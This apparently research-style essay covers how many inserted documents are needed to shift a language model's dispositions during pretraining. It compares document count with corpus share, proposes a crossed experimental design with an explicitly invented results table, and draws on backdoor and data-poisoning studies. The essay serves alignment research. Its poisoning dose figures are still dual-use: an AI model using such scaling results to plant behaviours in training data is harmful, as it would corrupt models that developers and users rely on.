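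A developer would also have to know how much the filter misses. Tice and colleagues designed their blocklist to catch all 230 documents in a labelled set of stories and discussions about misaligned AI. A filter that misses 1% of such documents would still have about a 10% chance of catching all 230, and theirs had a better chance because they adjusted it to pass this test. To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than one in 10,000 harmful documents, a developer would need to run it on about 30,000 new labelled harmful documents without missing any.

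## Extrapolating from small experiments

A developer who cannot afford to search for the required dose at full scale has to measure it in a smaller corpus and extrapolate. In the earlier example, 1,000 documents were enough in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The forecast for 10 trillion tokens was 1,000 documents at a dose exponent of 0 and one million at an exponent of 1. At 0.24, the upper limit from the backdoor runs, it would be about 5,200.

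Such forecasts are sensitive to small errors in the exponent. Over a thousandfold increase in corpus size, an error of 0.1 doubles or halves the forecast, and an error of 0.3 changes it by a factor of eight. No experiment on preferences or dispositions has come close to measuring the exponent to within 0.1.

### Short continued-pretraining runs

Continued pretraining is the way to test alignment documents that takes the least compute, because it starts from a finished model and can be very short. But in a small corpus, even a modest number of documents is a very large share. Suppose a researcher trains a model on 100 million tokens, 10% of them from 10,000 inserted documents, and the model's disposition changes. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, it would take only 10,000 documents to match the count but one billion to match the share. The experiment doesn't show which of the two should be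 matched.

Tice and colleagues obtained their strongest base-model result when synthetic documents made up half of a one-billion-token stage. Nobody would fill half of a 10-trillion-token corpus with alignment documents, and the result does not show that the same 500 million tokens would be enough in a corpus that size.

A short run is more informative when it fails than when it succeeds. If documents that make up half of the text have no effect, then a share of one half is not sufficient by itself, and the count must have been too low. Success is informative only when the share is small, which requires a longer run. The researcher could mix the same 10,000 documents evenly into 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, with the same learning rate throughout. If the effect is as strong at 0.1% of the text as at 10%, the share within the stage matters little. The longest run takes a hundred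 times as much compute as the shortest, so researchers may be tempted to do only the shortest.

### What a resumed checkpoint can replace

Researchers can also resume a half-finished pretraining run. Souly and colleagues did this with Pythia, restoring the optimiser's state as well as the model's weights and keeping the original batch size. The optimiser's state includes running averages of past gradients, which affect the size of each update, so the added steps closely resembled steps in the original run.

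This makes a resumed run a good substitute for a short stretch of pretraining. It shows how quickly a model that already knows a language learns from inserted text at a given density, and whether the arrangement of that text matters. Souly and colleagues also asked whether resumed runs approximate training from scratch. Document count mattered more than corpus share in both settings. This is encouraging, but the settings used different models and behaviours, so it was not a direct comparison.

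A resumed run cannot reproduce the long gaps between inserted documents in a full run. If 250 documents were spread over Pythia's full pretraining, they would be about 570 steps apart, but the resumed runs averaged about one inserted sequence per step even at the lowest insertion rate. The resumed runs therefore provide little evidence about how much a model forgets between widely spaced documents.

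For a disposition, these experiments also leave out most of the variation in competing text. Most of the runs began after 71,000 steps, when Pythia had trained on about 149 billion tokens. Another 300 steps add only 0.4%, so every run includes almost the same number of competing documents. The experiment would show a constant count even if the required dose were proportional to the number of competing documents.

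Starting from several checkpoints would partly fix this. At the last of Souly and colleagues' three starting points, the model has seen four times as much clean text as at the first. If a disposition needed a fixed share among competing documents, the last checkpoint would need about four times as many inserted documents as the first. The difference could be smaller, because text inserted late may affect the model more than the competing text before it. Still, this would be a useful first test that takes little compute.

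### A design that separates count from share

*Hubble*, with its two model sizes and two corpus sizes, comes closest to the necessary experiment. For each combination, the researchers also trained a model without inserted text. The smaller corpus is the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one. The researchers randomly assigned each inserted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so a single run tested six doses. To keep these counts accurate, they removed 7,540 clean documents that matched inserted text. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

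Testing six doses in one run works because a model can memorise one passage and not another. An experimenter could do the same with preferences by giving dozens of unrelated product pairs different document counts. But a model has only one general tendency towards honesty, so each dose requires its own run. Two corpus sizes are also too few to test for a power law, because any two points fit one.

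A suitable design for a disposition might use models with 400 million parameters and corpora of 8, 32 and 128 billion tokens. The experimenter would mix 0, 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 or 64,000 distinct documents of 1,000 tokens into each corpus, and train three models with different random seeds for every combination. Repeating this with 1.6 billion parameters brings the total to 90 models. The nonzero counts and the corpus sizes both increase by factors of four, so some combinations have exactly the same share. For example, the documents make up 0.05% of the corpus when there are 4,000 in the smallest, 16,000 in the middle one or 64,000 in the largest.

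The highest count should be low enough that more documents would strengthen the effect. The experimenter can run a pilot on the smallest corpus to find where the effect levels off, then lower the whole range if necessary.

A further set of runs should vary only the number of competing documents. In the 32-billion-token corpus, the experimenter would cut that number to a quarter in one version and quadruple it in another, using neutral text to keep the total length the same. The extra competing documents could be synthetic. Training both versions at five doses with three seeds each would add 30 small models.

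Finally, the experimenter would test all 120 models before and after identical post-training. Without the second test, the design would yield an exponent only for base models, which few people use.

Pretraining all of these models takes about 6 trillion tokens. At six floating-point operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10²² operations. By the same formula, each 6.9-billion-parameter model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, and it used about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. If the small models ran as efficiently, the whole design would take about as much processor time as one and a half of those runs, plus the time for post-training.

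### Recovering the exponent

For each model with inserted documents, let the effect be its score minus the average score of clean models with the same number of parameters and the same corpus size. The experimenter then fits

**effect = β₀ + β₁ ln(count) + β₂ ln(corpus tokens) + β₃ ln(parameters)**

To find the required count, fix the effect at a target *E* and solve for the count:

**ln(count) = (E − β₀ − β₂ ln(corpus tokens) − β₃ ln(parameters)) ÷ β₁**

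The required count is therefore proportional to corpus size raised to the dose exponent *a* = −β₂/β₁, and inversely proportional to model size raised to the power *b* = β₃/β₁. If only the count matters, β₂ is zero and so is *a*. If only the share matters, enlarging the corpus has the same effect as reducing the count by the same factor, so β₂ = −β₁ and *a* is 1.

The next table gives invented effects, in percentage points, for the 400-million-parameter models.

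| Documents | 8 billion tokens | 32 billion | 128 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 4,000 | 14.0 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| 16,000 | 22.0 | 19.6 | 17.2 |
| 64,000 | 30.0 | 27.6 | 25.2 |

The effect depends on both the document count and the corpus size. Along each row, where the count is fixed, quadrupling the corpus lowers the effect by 2.4 points. Share alone doesn't determine the effect either, since at a share of 0.05% it rises from 14.0 to 19.6 to 25.2 along the diagonal. Quadrupling the count adds 8 points, so *a* is 2.4 ÷ 8, or 0.3. Suppose every effect is 1.6 points higher in the larger models, which have four times as many parameters. Then *b* is 1.6 ÷ 8, or 0.2.

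A 15-point effect in the smaller models requires doses of about 4,800, 7,200 and 10,900 documents. Extrapolating from 128 billion to 10 trillion tokens multiplies the last figure by 78^0.3, which gives about 40,000. A model with 100 billion parameters is 250 times as large, so it would need a third as many, or about 13,000.

Real results would be noisier. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well small models predict the best pretraining data, found that benchmark scores of otherwise identical models could have a standard deviation of up to 2 points. With that much noise in the invented experiment, the 95% range for *a* would be about 0.14 to 0.46, and the forecast of 40,000 could be too high or too low by a factor of two.

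Most of that uncertainty comes from the clean models. Every effect at a given model size and corpus size depends on the same three clean runs, so an error in their average shifts all of those effects together. Training twelve clean models instead of three for each combination would narrow the range for *a* to about 0.2–0.4.

The estimate of *b* is less certain because it comes from two model sizes only a factor of four apart. Its 95% range would be about −0.06 to 0.46. Over a 250-fold increase in parameters, that range adds another factor of four of uncertainty in either direction. Any extra money would probably be best spent on a larger second model.

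The competing-document runs help to explain the corpus coefficient. If quadrupling the competing documents alone also lowers the effect by 2.4 points, competition would account for the whole reduction from a larger corpus, and a developer could lower the required dose by filtering out competing documents. If quadrupling them makes no difference, unrelated text must be weakening the effect in some other way, such as by giving the model more time to forget.

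Published results can go into the same regression, but they rarely determine all of its coefficients. In the company-preference runs of *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, model size and corpus size increased together, so the regression can estimate only *a* − *b*. The estimate is about 0.18 using the ten base-model results at the two lower shares. Adding the five results at the highest share, where the effect had levelled off, raises it to 0.26. This small change shows how saturated runs can make the share look more important than it is.

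After post-training, the regression may fail altogether. If larger doses add almost nothing, as in the largest of those models, β₁ is close to zero and *a* is a ratio of two small, noisy numbers. The experimenter should then report that no tested dose reached the target and omit the exponent.

### Whether small models predict larger ones

The accuracy of an extrapolated dose also depends on small models responding to data much as large ones do. Developers already rely on this similarity when they train small proxy models to compare candidate datasets before an expensive run.

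Magnusson and colleagues tested extrapolation from small experiments by training 1,050 models on 25 corpora, using 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that gave better benchmark scores in a small model also did so at 1 billion parameters. Rankings from 150-million-parameter models were right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to results from several model sizes and extrapolating it. None gave better decisions for the same amount of computation than ranking the corpora at a single size.

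How well small models predicted the ranking depended heavily on the test. They did so on easy science questions with a tiny fraction of the full computation, but on a set of yes-or-no questions they barely beat chance until they were nearly as large as the target model. Using the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy often helped. On two programming tests, it raised the share of correct predictions from near chance to about 80%.

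Training on documents about AI behaviour may make both the aligned and the misaligned answers in a test of disposition more probable, simply because the model has seen more text on the subject. An experimenter who tracks only the probability of the aligned answer could mistake this familiarity for a change in preference. Comparing the probabilities of the two answers avoids this mistake, but in *DataDecide*, measures that took account of wrong answers were often less predictive at small scales.

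Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that dataset rankings from proxy models also depend on the learning rate. They compared 23 datasets using proxies of 70 million to 125 million parameters and larger target models of up to 1 billion. They tuned the target models' training settings separately for each dataset. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between proxy and target was below 0.75 (1 is a perfect match). It rose above 0.92 when they lowered the proxies' learning rate below 0.0001. In one comparison, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the order of a web corpus and a more strictly deduplicated version of it.

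They explain this by considering a single training step. If the step is very small, its effect on the test loss depends on how well the gradients from the training and test data align. A larger step adds a term for the curvature of the loss, which differs between datasets and can reverse their ranking.

A low learning rate may be good for comparing two styles of alignment document, but it would be a poor choice for measuring the required dose, because that dose rises as the learning rate falls. Wang and colleagues recommend learning rates 10 to 100 times below the standard ones. At those rates, a proxy model might show no effect from a dose that would work well in ordinary training.

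Neither study helps to choose between count and share, because both define a dataset by its proportions, so a larger model trains on more text from every source while the shares stay the same. An 80% success rate in predicting which corpus is better is also little help in predicting how much a given dose will change a model's behaviour. The step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is less than sevenfold, whereas the step from 1.6 billion to 100 billion is more than sixtyfold.

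Small models can also show no sign of an effect, as happened with the 4-billion-parameter model in Baines and colleagues' experiment. Magnusson and colleagues found that the performance curves for different corpora often crossed as models grew.

The crossed design allows a modest check on forecasts made from it. The experimenter can fit the regression without the 1.6-billion-parameter models trained on 128 billion tokens, then predict the effects in those models. If the prediction errors are much larger than the variation between seeds, the power law has failed within the tested range, and a forecast for 10 trillion tokens would be little better than a guess.
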